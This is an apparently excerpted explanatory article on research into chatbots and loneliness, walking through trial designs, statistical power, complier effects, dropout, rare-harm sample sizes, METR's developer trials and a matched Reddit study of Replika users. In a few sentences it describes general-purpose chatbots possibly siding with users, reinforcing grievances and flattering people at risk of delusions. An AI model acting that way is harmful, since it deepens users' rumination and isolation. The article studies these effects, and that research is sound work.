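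An effect can be real and still be small, however, and large trials are good at detecting small effects. A rule of thumb gives the smallest difference, in standard deviations, that a trial with two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting:

**Smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2 ÷ people per group)**

Fréget and colleagues expected about 4,000 people per group to finish, which gives 0.06 standard deviations. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), gives the same figure. If people's answers on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2.5, that is a difference of 0.15 points. The same average could result from everyone becoming lonelier by 0.15 points, or from one person in 20 becoming lonelier by 3 points while nobody else changes. The second case would worry a doctor much more.

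The researchers never saw the conversations, and participants counted for themselves the days they had one. Still, enough people followed the instruction to raise emotional and social use of AI substantially. The plan allowed for 20% of participants to drop out. In a pilot with 1,000 people, the chatbot group was no more likely to drop out than the control group.

The French trial tested the effects of deliberately talking to an AI about one's life every day, which most chatbot users don't do. In a separate 28-day trial that Shi and colleagues describe, about 43% of conversations involved emotional support when the researchers assigned personal topics, but only about 10% did when people chose their own. The French results therefore don't show that using a chatbot for practical tasks, such as finding a recipe, makes people lonely.

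### Pleasant conversations, lonelier people

The French participants liked the conversations that seem to have made them lonelier. According to Osmonbekov, the chatbot group rated them as enjoyable, and as more pleasant on average than the control group did. (This particular comparison isn't fully random. The only people in the control group with personal AI conversations to rate were those who had chosen to have some.)

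Osmonbekov also writes that participants thought the conversations went better than they would have with a human. But the analysis plan's outcomes include no such comparison, only a rating of how pleasant or unpleasant the AI conversations were.

A pleasant conversation with a chatbot can leave someone worse off if it replaces something better. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that talking to an AI may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, which could make people slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. Suppose a person has one conversation a day, and each lifts their mood by one point for an hour. They gain seven point-hours over a week. If they also skip a dinner with friends that would have lifted their mood by two points for four hours, they lose eight. The week is slightly worse than it would have been, but all seven conversations deserve a good rating, and those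 ratings don't capture the missed dinner.

The effect may also be too small to notice. Loneliness varies from week to week for many reasons, and nobody could detect a change of 0.15 points in their own life, let alone trace it to a chatbot. Such a change is visible only in the average of thousands of people. It's also possible that the people who enjoyed the conversations most were not the ones who became lonelier. Averages don't show whether both things happened to the same people.

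This is a more serious problem for testimonials than who gives them. A coin toss put these people in the chatbot group, so their good ratings can't be due to only AI enthusiasts choosing to chat. If a journalist had interviewed them all, most might have spoken warmly about their conversations, and the journalist might have concluded that chatting was good for them.

We should therefore believe Replika users who say that their companion comforts them, but we shouldn't conclude that it makes them less lonely over time. Similarly, we should believe users who complain about a chatbot without concluding that it harmed them, because someone may hate a chatbot that questions their grievances and still be better off for it.

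### Taking ChatGPT away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from other devices.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also interacted with more people in person and reported more social support, but didn't work significantly more or less. Two weeks after the experiment, when people could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. Mood and broader measures of well-being did not differ significantly between the groups.

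Few of these people used ChatGPT as a friend. About 84% used it mostly for productivity, and only 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may replace small requests for help that bring people together. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues instead of using AI. This may be only part of the explanation, since only about 8% of the written answers explicitly mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked an AI.

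The researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed. About 42% of the answers described improvement, and another 42% described little or no change. Those answers would mean little without the one-day group for comparison.

The evidence is weaker than for the French trial. Dolan (2026) points out in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that the researchers had planned the trial to detect differences of at least 0.30 standard deviations. The reported result implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.19. When a trial is small for the effect it studies, only unusually large estimates reach statistical significance, so significant estimates tend to be exaggerated.

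Dropout also differed between the groups. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group didn't complete the final survey, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they weighted the data to adjust for this. Dolan reports that about 81% of the two-week group kept to the break, but that counts only people who finished. Of all 306 people assigned to two weeks, 214 (70%) both finished and kept to the break.

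Still, the results of the two trials are consistent. Adding personal conversations with AI made people lonelier and led them to eat alone more often, while taking AI away made people less lonely and more sociable. Neither result relies on people's own judgment of whether AI was good for them.

### Trials with happier or emptier results

Other trials seem at first to conflict with these findings. De Freitas and colleagues, whose analysis of app-store reviews couldn't establish cause and effect, also ran experiments in which people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes. This reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than activities such as watching YouTube videos. Loneliness also fell when people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes every day for a week.

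The results of the 15-minute experiment comparing these activities exclude the 305 of 601 recruits who failed comprehension checks. Removing people before random assignment keeps the groups comparable, although the results then apply only to those who understood the instructions. Removing them after assignment is riskier because, if one activity's instructions are harder to follow, that group will lose more of its careless or tired members than the others, and chance will no longer decide who is in each group.

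*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes a less encouraging trial. Every day for two weeks, 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal.

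*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared Replika with word games over 21 days. Among its 183 participants, Replika had no overall effect on social health or relationships.

Results are better for some chatbots built to improve well-being. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of such a tool at several universities. Loneliness fell over the semester among students with and without the tool, presumably because they made friends, but it fell slightly faster among those with it. The standardised coefficient for the difference in pace was −0.03 for loneliness and 0.04 for belonging. If the researchers had studied only students with the tool, they could easily have credited it with the entire fall in loneliness.

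The largest benefits come from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to provide psychotherapy. The trial, published in 2025, included 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Some used Therabot for four weeks while the others were on a waiting list. Among people with depression, scores on a symptom questionnaire fell by about 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. More than 40% of the improvement that a simple before-and-after study would have reported therefore also occurred without Therabot, but a large benefit remains.

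| Trial | Participants | Chatbot | Comparison | Duration | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | Any AI tool, for personal conversations | Usual behaviour | 28 days | Loneliness, life satisfaction, depressed mood | All worse |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 regular ChatGPT users | None (AI assistants blocked) | One day without AI | 14 days | Loneliness | Slightly better without AI |
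| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183 people | Replika | Word games | 21 days | Social health and relationships | No overall effect |
| UBC | 296 new students | Supportive chatbot | Texting a fellow student, or a short journal entry | 2 weeks | Loneliness | Same as journal, worse than texting |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 601 recruits, 305 of them excluded | Friendly chatbot | Talking to a person, or other activities such as YouTube | 15 minutes | Loneliness just afterwards | Same as a person, better than YouTube |
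| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Students at several universities | Well-being tool | Control group without the tool | During a semester | Loneliness, belonging | Slightly better |
| Therabot trial | 210 adults with, or at risk of, mental health problems | Therapy chatbot | Waiting list | 4 weeks | Symptoms | Much better |

Some of these results conflict less than they appear to, because a small trial can find no effect even when there is one. By the rule of thumb, the Replika trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, as could the student trial, which had about 100 people per group. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start might lower this to about 0.3. Either trial could easily have missed an effect in either direction as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes nearly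 1,600 people per group.

### Better than what?

A trial measures the difference between two activities, so its result depends on both. Suppose loneliness scores fall by 3 points among people who use a chatbot, 3 among people who keep a journal, 5 among people who text a fellow student and 1 among people who do nothing in particular. A trial that compares the chatbot with doing nothing will show a benefit of 2 points. A comparison with journaling will show no effect, and in a comparison with texting, chatbot users will end up 2 points lonelier than the control group. All three results are correct, but a headline that reports only one of them could mislead.

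Researchers choose a comparison to suit the question. Word games and journals, like a chatbot, take up time and give people a daily task. If the chatbot does no better than these, its conversation may have added little to the benefits of having a routine and taking part in a study. Comparing the chatbot with a waiting list can't separate the effect of conversation from those benefits. It may even make the chatbot look better than it is, because people who expect treatment soon may put off looking for help elsewhere, and people who hoped to get the chatbot straight away may feel let down.

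A waiting list is still a reasonable comparison, because many people who want therapy have to wait for it. For them, the relevant question is whether Therabot is better than waiting, and the trial clearly answers that question. It doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, or that its advantage over a good self-help book would be nearly as large as its advantage over waiting.

The control group in the French trial went on living as before. For someone considering daily personal conversations with an AI, this is probably the most useful comparison, and a demanding one, since it includes the friends, television and sleep that the conversations might displace. A lonely person with few friends has less company to lose than the average French adult, so the conversations could harm most people slightly and still help that person.

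The choice of human partner also matters. De Freitas and colleagues found that a chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as a person did, but in the UBC trial, a person was clearly better. De Freitas and colleagues compared single 15-minute conversations, whereas students in the UBC trial had two weeks to get to know someone who had just started at the same university and might also be looking for friends. A chatbot could well relieve loneliness as much as a stranger does in a first conversation, but less than someone the student might meet for coffee.

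### Feeling better for an hour

The trials also measured loneliness at different times. De Freitas and colleagues asked about it right after a conversation, when any comfort from the chatbot should be near its peak. The UBC and French researchers asked after weeks of conversations.

Ruo-Ning Li, who led the UBC trial, told 404 Media that people do feel better when researchers ask them about loneliness or connection right after they talk to a chatbot. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, Li's team set out to test whether such brief boosts add up to lasting relief. They apparently didn't for these students. Dunigan Folk, who has also studied chatbots and loneliness, suggested to 404 Media that chatbots may be "social junk food", pleasant in the moment but less nourishing than human relationships.

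Suppose a conversation lowers someone's loneliness from 50 to 40 on a 100-point scale, but it returns to 50 by the next morning. Researchers who measure loneliness before and after each conversation will find a 10-point improvement every day of the study, while those who measure it only on the first and last mornings will find no change. Daily improvements therefore don't necessarily mean that loneliness fell over the course of the study.

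Temporary relief still has value. People take painkillers for headaches without expecting fewer headaches next month, and an hour of feeling less alone at night may matter a great deal. Such relief can also coexist with long-term harm. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* reports that one participant in the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues called the chatbot's replies "perfect, to be honest". Some of the French participants might have written the same on evenings when they ate alone.

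Timing can't explain every difference, though. The Therabot and French trials both lasted about four weeks and reached opposite conclusions.

### Is it the chatbot or the people?

One obvious explanation is that Therabot's developers built it to treat mental health problems, while the French participants could use any AI tool, such as ChatGPT or its French rival Le Chat. A therapy chatbot might encourage someone to call a friend or try a new way of handling a problem, but a general-purpose chatbot may be more likely to agree that the friend has behaved badly. In their plan, Fréget and colleagues suggested that AI might side with users in conflicts and reinforce their grievances instead of helping repair the relationship.

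Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues show that a chatbot's design can affect how much a 15-minute conversation reduces loneliness. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect, so typing to a chatbot was evidently not enough on its own to make people feel less lonely. One instructed to be helpful but not empathetic reduced loneliness a little, and a helpful, empathetic and upbeat one reduced it the most.

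But designing a chatbot to help people doesn't guarantee a lasting benefit. The UBC researchers based their chatbot, Sam, on principles from relationship science, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, but it did no better than a one-sentence journal entry. Replika, which was built for companionship, did no better than word games.

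Differences between the participants may matter as much as differences between the chatbots. People joined the Therabot trial because they had symptoms or were at high risk, so they had plenty of room to improve. Most French adults are not clinically depressed, so they have less room to improve. The studies also measured different outcomes, and therapy could relieve someone's depression without giving them more company.

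These explanations are hard to separate because the Therabot and French trials differ in nearly everything except length. Random assignment makes the groups within each trial comparable, but nobody randomly assigned people to one trial or the other. To find out whether a therapy chatbot is better than ChatGPT, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to one or the other and measure the same outcomes after the same number of weeks. A third group that carried on as usual would show whether either was better than no chatbot.

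## What does random assignment leave uncorrected?

Random assignment prevents selection bias only in the comparison that researchers randomise. If they randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot but let each person decide how long to use it, they can compare the versions fairly. A comparison of heavy and light users in the same trial is still as open to self-selection as any survey. News reports about one of the best-known chatbot trials often did not distinguish between these two kinds of comparison.

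### What chance decided and what people decided

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT on accounts the researchers gave them, and had to chat for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text only, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a distant, professional one. They also randomly assigned the type of daily topic, which was personal (such as a treasured memory), impersonal (such as how to budget) or left up to the participant.

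According to the October 2025 version of the paper, neither the type of chatbot nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on ChatGPT or problematic use. This is experimental evidence because people were assigned to groups at random, but it doesn't rule out small effects. With about 330 people per type of chatbot, the rule of thumb from the previous section gives a smallest detectable difference of 0.22 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's starting scores. The trial could also have missed early effects on dependence and problematic use, because the researchers first measured these after a week of chatting.

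Participants decided how much to chat. They averaged about five minutes a day, but a few went far beyond the minimum. Whichever group they were in, people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. Because the trial did not randomise the amount of use, this correlation does not show that heavier use caused these outcomes.

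On average, the participants were less lonely at the end of the month, but they also socialised less. As in the four-week study of Ash, we can't tell how much of either change would have happened anyway, because nobody was assigned to go without a chatbot.

### Did heavy use make people lonelier?

The researchers accounted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes the simplest alternative explanation. That adjustment can't account for what happened during the month. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 equally lonely participants, 100 go through a breakup in the second week. Half of those 100 become heavy users, compared with a tenth of the rest. The heavy users then number 140, of whom 36% have just had a breakup, compared with 6% of the light users. If a breakup raises loneliness by one point, heavy users' loneliness will rise by 0.36 points on average and light users' by 0.06,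 even if ChatGPT has no effect on anyone.

Heavy use may still cause loneliness. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* quotes Cathy Mengying Fang, who led the trial, asking which causes the other. The effect could run both ways. Hedrih (2026) describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for a year and found that loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, which may then make them lonelier. That study was also observational, so it doesn't settle the direction of causation.

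Some coverage was less careful. Fortune (2025) opened its report by saying that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier". Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* has the subheading "Higher chatbot usage translates to higher loneliness". According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang had warned against concluding that more use necessarily has bad consequences.

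*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's summary of their own research, describes the links with heavy use as "not causal". But it also states that impersonal conversations "tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy usage". Participants were randomly assigned a type of conversation, but they chose how heavily to use ChatGPT.

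A subtler version of the problem affects the first results, from March 2025, in which Phang and colleagues reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users "when controlling for usage duration". The study assigned voice or text at random, but participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so adjusting for duration can reintroduce self-selection.

Suppose a trial randomly assigns 300 people to a text chatbot and 300 to a voice chatbot, with 100 lonely people in each group, and neither chatbot affects loneliness. In the text group, 80 of the lonely people and 20 of the others chat for a long time. Voice is more fun, so 80 of the lonely people and 120 of the others chat for a long time in that group. Among people who chat for a long time, 80% of text users but only 40% of voice users are lonely, so voice seems to protect against loneliness. This is collider bias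 again, because both loneliness and the type of chatbot affect how long people chat. Comparing everyone in the two assigned groups would correctly show no difference.

### When people ignore their assignment

Participants whom chance gave a voice could still type to ChatGPT, so some of them may have used the voice very little. Deviations like this shrink the intention-to-treat effect, the difference between the groups as assigned. Researchers can estimate the effect of actual use if they know how far the assignment changed what people did:

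**Effect on compliers = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (share who use the chatbot when assigned to it − share who use it when not assigned to it)**

Compliers are people who use the chatbot if the researchers ask them to and don't otherwise. In a trial where 70% of the chatbot group and 30% of the control group use a chatbot, they make up 40% of the participants. If the chatbot group ends up lonelier by 0.05 standard deviations, the effect on compliers is 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or 0.125. The table shows where the formula comes from:

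| Type of person | Share of each group | Uses a chatbot if assigned to it | Uses a chatbot if not assigned to it | Difference in loneliness between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would use one anyway | 30% | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Complier | 40% | Yes | No | 0.125 |
| Won't use one even if asked | 30% | No | No | 0 |
| **Everyone** | **100%** | **70%** | **30%** | **0.05** |

The zeros in the last column rest on the assumption that assignment affects people only by changing whether they use a chatbot. This could fail if, for instance, being told to have personal conversations makes people brood about their lives even when they never open the app. If the instruction alone made everyone lonelier by 0.02, the chatbot would account for only 0.03 of the 0.05, and the true effect on compliers would be 0.075, but the formula would still give 0.125.

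The calculation also assumes that nobody does the opposite of what the researchers ask, such as a person who would have used a chatbot but decides not to once assigned to use one. Dividing by 0.40 increases the margin of error as well as the effect, so a margin of 0.04 on the original difference becomes 0.10.

Even when all of this holds, the result applies only to compliers. In the example, the 30% who would use a chatbot anyway do so in both groups, so the trial cannot measure its effect on them. They are probably the most similar to people who write reviews and answer surveys. The French trial has the same gap because some of its control group chose to have personal conversations with AI.

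### Would the results hold for people who seek out companions?

The volunteers in the MIT trial differed from devoted companion users in other ways. They came from CloudResearch, which recruits people for paid studies, and earned $100 for finishing. Nearly 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode. Chatting with an assigned chatbot for five minutes a day is very different from naming a Replika companion and talking to it every night.

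The average effect in a randomized trial can hide a chatbot's effect on the people who would choose to use it. If one adult in ten would choose a companion chatbot, and it would make those people less lonely by 0.3 standard deviations and everyone else lonelier by 0.05, a trial that assigned it to typical adults would find them lonelier by 0.015 on average. No realistic trial could distinguish that from zero. A chatbot could just as easily be harmless to most people and bad for the few who are drawn to it.

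*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared Replika with word games and found no overall effect. Replika could have had opposite effects on different users that cancelled out, or it could have made little difference to anyone.

One remedy is to ask people what they would choose before assigning them at random. Shi and colleagues did this in experiments with five-minute conversations. Running the same design for several months, with people who were already about to download a companion app, would be much more informative about companion chatbots.

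### Knowing which group you are in

Control patients in a drug trial can take a dummy pill without knowing it, but participants in a chatbot trial know whether they are using a chatbot, so their expectations may affect their answers. A participant who has read that ChatGPT makes people lonely may look harder for signs of loneliness, and one who likes the researchers may want to give them good news. If expectations lead just one person in ten in the chatbot group to report being lonelier by half a standard deviation, the group's average loneliness rises by 0.05 standard deviations, as much as the entire effect in the example about compliers.

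It helps to give the control group a task that might do them good, such as the daily journal entry in the UBC trial, because the chatbot group then has less reason to expect a special benefit. It also helps to measure outcomes that leave less room for interpretation, such as the number of dinners eaten alone in the French trial.

The bias that remains after random assignment is smallest in comparisons between versions of a chatbot. A participant in the MIT trial who got the distant voice had no obvious way of knowing that other people's ChatGPT was friendlier. Phang and colleagues report that the engaging voice gave more emotional cues than the distant one, but users didn't respond with more of their own.

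### Losing people along the way

The MIT trial recruited 2,539 people, and 1,558 of them (61%) didn't complete it. Any who left after assignment could have unbalanced the groups. The nine combinations of chatbot and conversation type each ended with at least 99 people, and 109 on average, which suggests that no condition lost participants at a much higher rate than the others.

Similar dropout rates are reassuring, but they don't prove that the groups are still comparable, because different kinds of people may have left each one. For example, a trial might have two groups of 1,000, with half of each group feeling lonely at the end because the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. Each group loses 300 people. The control group's dropouts include 150 lonely people, but the chatbot group's include 200, because lonely people found the chatbot especially disappointing. Among those who remain, 50%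 of the control group and 43% of the chatbot group are lonely, so the chatbot appears to have reduced loneliness.

Researchers can weight the remaining participants or calculate worst-case bounds, with the same limits as in studies without random assignment. The best protection is to keep measuring people who stop using the chatbot, since their data go missing only if they also leave the study.

### Harms too rare for a trial

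Random assignment works well for loneliness, which everyone has to some degree. It works badly for a first psychotic episode. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two proportions, a trial needs roughly:

**People per group ≈ 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ is the share of people who would have the outcome without the chatbot, and p₂ the share with it. The number 7.85 reflects the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 80% chance of success. The table assumes that the chatbot doubles the risk:

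| Share affected without the chatbot | Share affected with it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

If the last row describes yearly risks, researchers would have to follow 470,000 people for a year and would expect about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. Smaller increases are far harder to detect. Researchers would need about 6.2 million people per group to detect a 10% rise in first psychotic episodes from the worldwide rate of 26.6 per 100,000 a year.

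If all 981 participants in the MIT trial had a yearly psychosis risk of 2 in 10,000, the expected number of cases in four weeks would be 0.015. Researchers would have to repeat the trial about 66 times to expect one case. Finding no cases in a trial of this size is therefore almost no evidence of safety. The four-week risk could still be as high as about 1 in 330, by the usual 95% standard.

The people at greatest risk are the least likely to be in a randomized trial, since an ethics committee would probably not let researchers assign people with schizophrenia to months of conversation with a flattering chatbot. Trials can instead study more common warning signs, such as lost sleep or a growing belief that one has a special mission. These trials need only a few thousand people, but they don't show how often the warning signs lead to illness. To study the illness itself, researchers need very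 large sets of records or studies that start with people who already have it.

### Developers who won't work without AI

A trial also needs people who are willing to be assigned to either group. This has become a problem for METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, in its studies of whether AI speeds up programmers.

In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced software developers list tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

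METR's study tested tools from early 2025. Much better ones have since replaced them, so the slowdown is no guide to today's AI. The gap between felt and measured speed still matters for testimonials of every kind. Selection can't explain the gap, because both numbers came from the same people doing the same work. METR's answer differed from the developers' only because it compared recorded times instead of asking them how much AI had helped.

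METR began a second trial in August 2025 and has since explained why its results are unreliable (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the original trial and 47 new ones took part, and the trial covered more than 800 tasks. More developers than before refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

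If developers hold back some tasks, a trial's result can be badly distorted even though the remaining tasks are randomly assigned. For example, if 100 tasks each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves one hour on 70 of them and eight hours on the other 30, it saves 31% of the total time. But if developers submit only the first 70 tasks, the trial will show a time saving of 10%.

METR estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer). It considers these estimates probably too low, for the reasons above, and only very weak evidence about the size of the change since early 2025. The second trial also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or worked on another task while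 they waited, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

Trials of companion chatbots could run into the same refusals, because people who can't face a month without their companion will not sign up for a study that might take it away. Among the developers, the missing people and tasks were fairly clearly those for which AI seemed most useful. The missing companion users, however, might be those whom the chatbot helps most or those who are most dependent on it, so we can't guess the direction of the error.

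### Trials that more people would accept

Researchers can avoid forcing anyone to use or give up a chatbot by offering free access to a randomly chosen half of a large group and letting everyone do as they like. The formula for compliers then gives the effect on people the offer persuaded to use the chatbot. A company that releases a new feature gradually could do much the same by choosing at random who gets it first.

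Trials that randomly assign an offer of AI access have to be large, because an offer changes few people's behaviour. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes nearly 1,600 people per group if everyone who gets the offer uses the AI and no one else does. If the offer raises use from 30% to 50%, the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.02 standard deviations, and the trial needs about 39,000 people per group.

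Randomly assigning existing users to cut down has another advantage, which is that the results apply to people who chose chatbots for themselves. Zhao and colleagues did this when they blocked AI assistants for two weeks. Users may accept limits more readily than a complete ban. Dolan (2026) reports on research in which limiting social media to an hour a day reduced loneliness among young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety. A trial that randomly set daily limits on a companion chatbot could show whether longer use makes people lonelier, a question the MIT trial left open.

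Quitting a chatbot can affect people differently from never having used one. Someone who loses a companion chatbot after two years may grieve for weeks. In a short trial, that grief would make continued use look beneficial, so researchers should keep measuring until it has had time to pass.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, and having researchers choose the tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers could then no longer hold back only the tasks that suit AI, but METR expects that even more of them would refuse to take part. Researchers could learn something about the developers who refuse by randomly varying the pay. If people who join only for a higher fee gain more from AI than people who join for a lower one, those who refuse both fees may well gain even more.

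Randomly assigning users to different versions of a chatbot is the easiest of these designs to accept, because everyone keeps a chatbot. A company could give some users a model that challenges delusions more firmly and compare their outcomes with those of other users. It might be able to include the 235,000 people per group needed to detect rare harms, although it couldn't tell from conversations alone who had fallen ill. The comparison would show which version is safer, but not whether either is better than no chatbot.

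The need for consent also limits random assignment, because the participants will again be people who chose to take part. Phang and colleagues reasonably argue that users should know about experiments on their emotional well-being and opt in, especially when the researchers are looking for harm.

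## Can matched comparison groups stand in for random assignment?

Trials of companion chatbots have lasted weeks rather than years, and most participants had not sought one out. To follow people who chose a chatbot themselves, researchers usually have to compare them with people who didn't. If the two groups were alike beforehand, the nonusers' outcomes show how the users would have fared without the chatbot, but researchers can't easily tell whether the groups were alike.

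### Matching users with similar nonusers

Researchers could try to pair each user with a nonuser who has exactly the same traits. But 20 yes-or-no traits already make more than a million combinations, so most users would have no exact match. The propensity score gets around this by reducing all the measured traits to one number, a person's estimated probability of becoming a user. The procedure goes like this:

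1. Record the traits of users and nonusers from before the users started.
2. Fit a model, usually a logistic regression, that predicts from these traits who became a user. Each person's predicted probability is their propensity score.
3. Pair users with nonusers who have similar scores, or sort everyone into groups with similar scores, called strata. Drop people who have no counterpart.
4. Check that the matched users and nonusers have similar averages on every trait, and revise the model if they don't.
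5. Compare outcomes within each pair or stratum, and average the differences.

Take the 1,000 adults from the example about coin tosses, of whom 300 are lonely. As before, 60% of the lonely people and 20% of the others choose to use a chatbot. Suppose also that 40% of lonely people and 10% of the others are depressed, whether or not they use one:

| Propensity score | Users | Depressed users | Nonusers | Depressed nonusers |
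|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (lonely) | 180 | 72 (40%) | 120 | 48 (40%) |
| 0.2 (not lonely) | 140 | 14 (10%) | 560 | 56 (10%) |
| **Everyone** | **320** | **86 (27%)** | **680** | **104 (15%)** |

Overall, users are almost twice as likely to be depressed, but the difference disappears among people with the same loneliness score. Matching works here because loneliness is the only thing that affects both use and depression, and the researchers measured it. Random assignment would have balanced everything else too, while matching balances only the variables in the model and anything closely related to them.

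### Comparing changes instead of levels

Matched groups may still differ, so researchers often compare how much each group changed:

**Difference-in-differences = (users after − users before) − (nonusers after − nonusers before)**

Suppose average distress on a 10-point scale rises from 5 to 7 among people who start using a companion chatbot, and from 5 to 6 among matched nonusers over the same year. The estimated effect of the chatbot is (7 − 5) − (6 − 5), or 1. A before-and-after comparison of users alone would give an estimate of 2. The matched estimate would still be 1 if the nonusers had gone from 3 to 4, because a constant difference between the groups cancels out.

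The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the chatbot, users' distress would have changed by as much as nonusers' did. If users' distress rose by 2 points but would have done so anyway, the chatbot had no effect. Researchers can't check this assumption directly, because it concerns a counterfactual. They can check whether distress followed the same trend in both groups before anyone started using the chatbot, but this can miss a problem because people often start using a companion at a turning point. Someone who downloads Replika in June, after their marriage ends in May, could have followed the same trend as nonusers until April.

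### Replika users on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, applied both methods to Reddit. They consider random assignment "neither practical nor ethical" for companion chatbots. The trials described earlier contradict this, at least for periods of a few weeks. But their study covers a full year of use by people who chose Replika themselves, which no trial has done.

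The researchers started with 10,643 people who had posted in the main Replika forum between January 2023 and February 2025, and kept the 3,451 who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep". They collected everything these people wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post or comment in any Replika forum. They did the same for three comparison groups:

| Group | Where the researchers found them | People before matching | People after matching |
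|---|---|---|---|
| Replika users | Replika forum | 3,451 | 1,984 |
| Users of other chatbots | Forums about ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude | 13,383 | 5,849 |
| Users of voice assistants | Forums about Alexa and Google Assistant | 13,016 | 5,657 |
| People who didn't post about AI | Forums about films and cute animals | 10,055 | 6,770 |

People in the last group had no start date, so the researchers assigned them dates with the same spread over time as the Replika users' start dates.

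The propensity model used how often people posted, the 500 most common words, psychological categories of words, and how often people had expressed grief, loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress or suicidal thoughts. Matching reduced the largest difference in any of these traits from 0.42 to 0.23 standard deviations. That is within the researchers' limit of 0.25, but many statisticians prefer 0.1. For comparison, giving up ChatGPT for two weeks changed loneliness by only 0.10 standard deviations in the trial described earlier. Matching also removed 43% of the Replika users, so the results don't cover users without close counterparts in the other groups.

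Language models of an older, simpler kind then judged whether each post sounded lonely, depressed and so on. The table shows the difference-in-differences estimates, which are presumably percentage points of a person's posts:

| Posts that express | Compared with users of other chatbots | Compared with users of voice assistants | Compared with people who didn't post about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
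| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Stress | +0.65 | +1.35 | +2.12 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.54 |

An increase of 0.58 points would mean about one extra lonely post in every 170. The results for loneliness and suicidal thoughts are the most consistent, because a separate comparison of the matched groups also found clear increases against all three comparison groups. The two methods disagree on some other outcomes. For example, compared with users of voice assistants, Replika users expressed 20% less anxiety in the matched comparison but slightly more in the table.

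Yuan and colleagues call the effects mixed because they also found changes they consider possible benefits. Replika users wrote more about people and expressed more grief than users of other chatbots or voice assistants. The researchers suggest that expressing grief may help people work through difficult emotions, but the difference could also mean that Replika users had more to grieve about.

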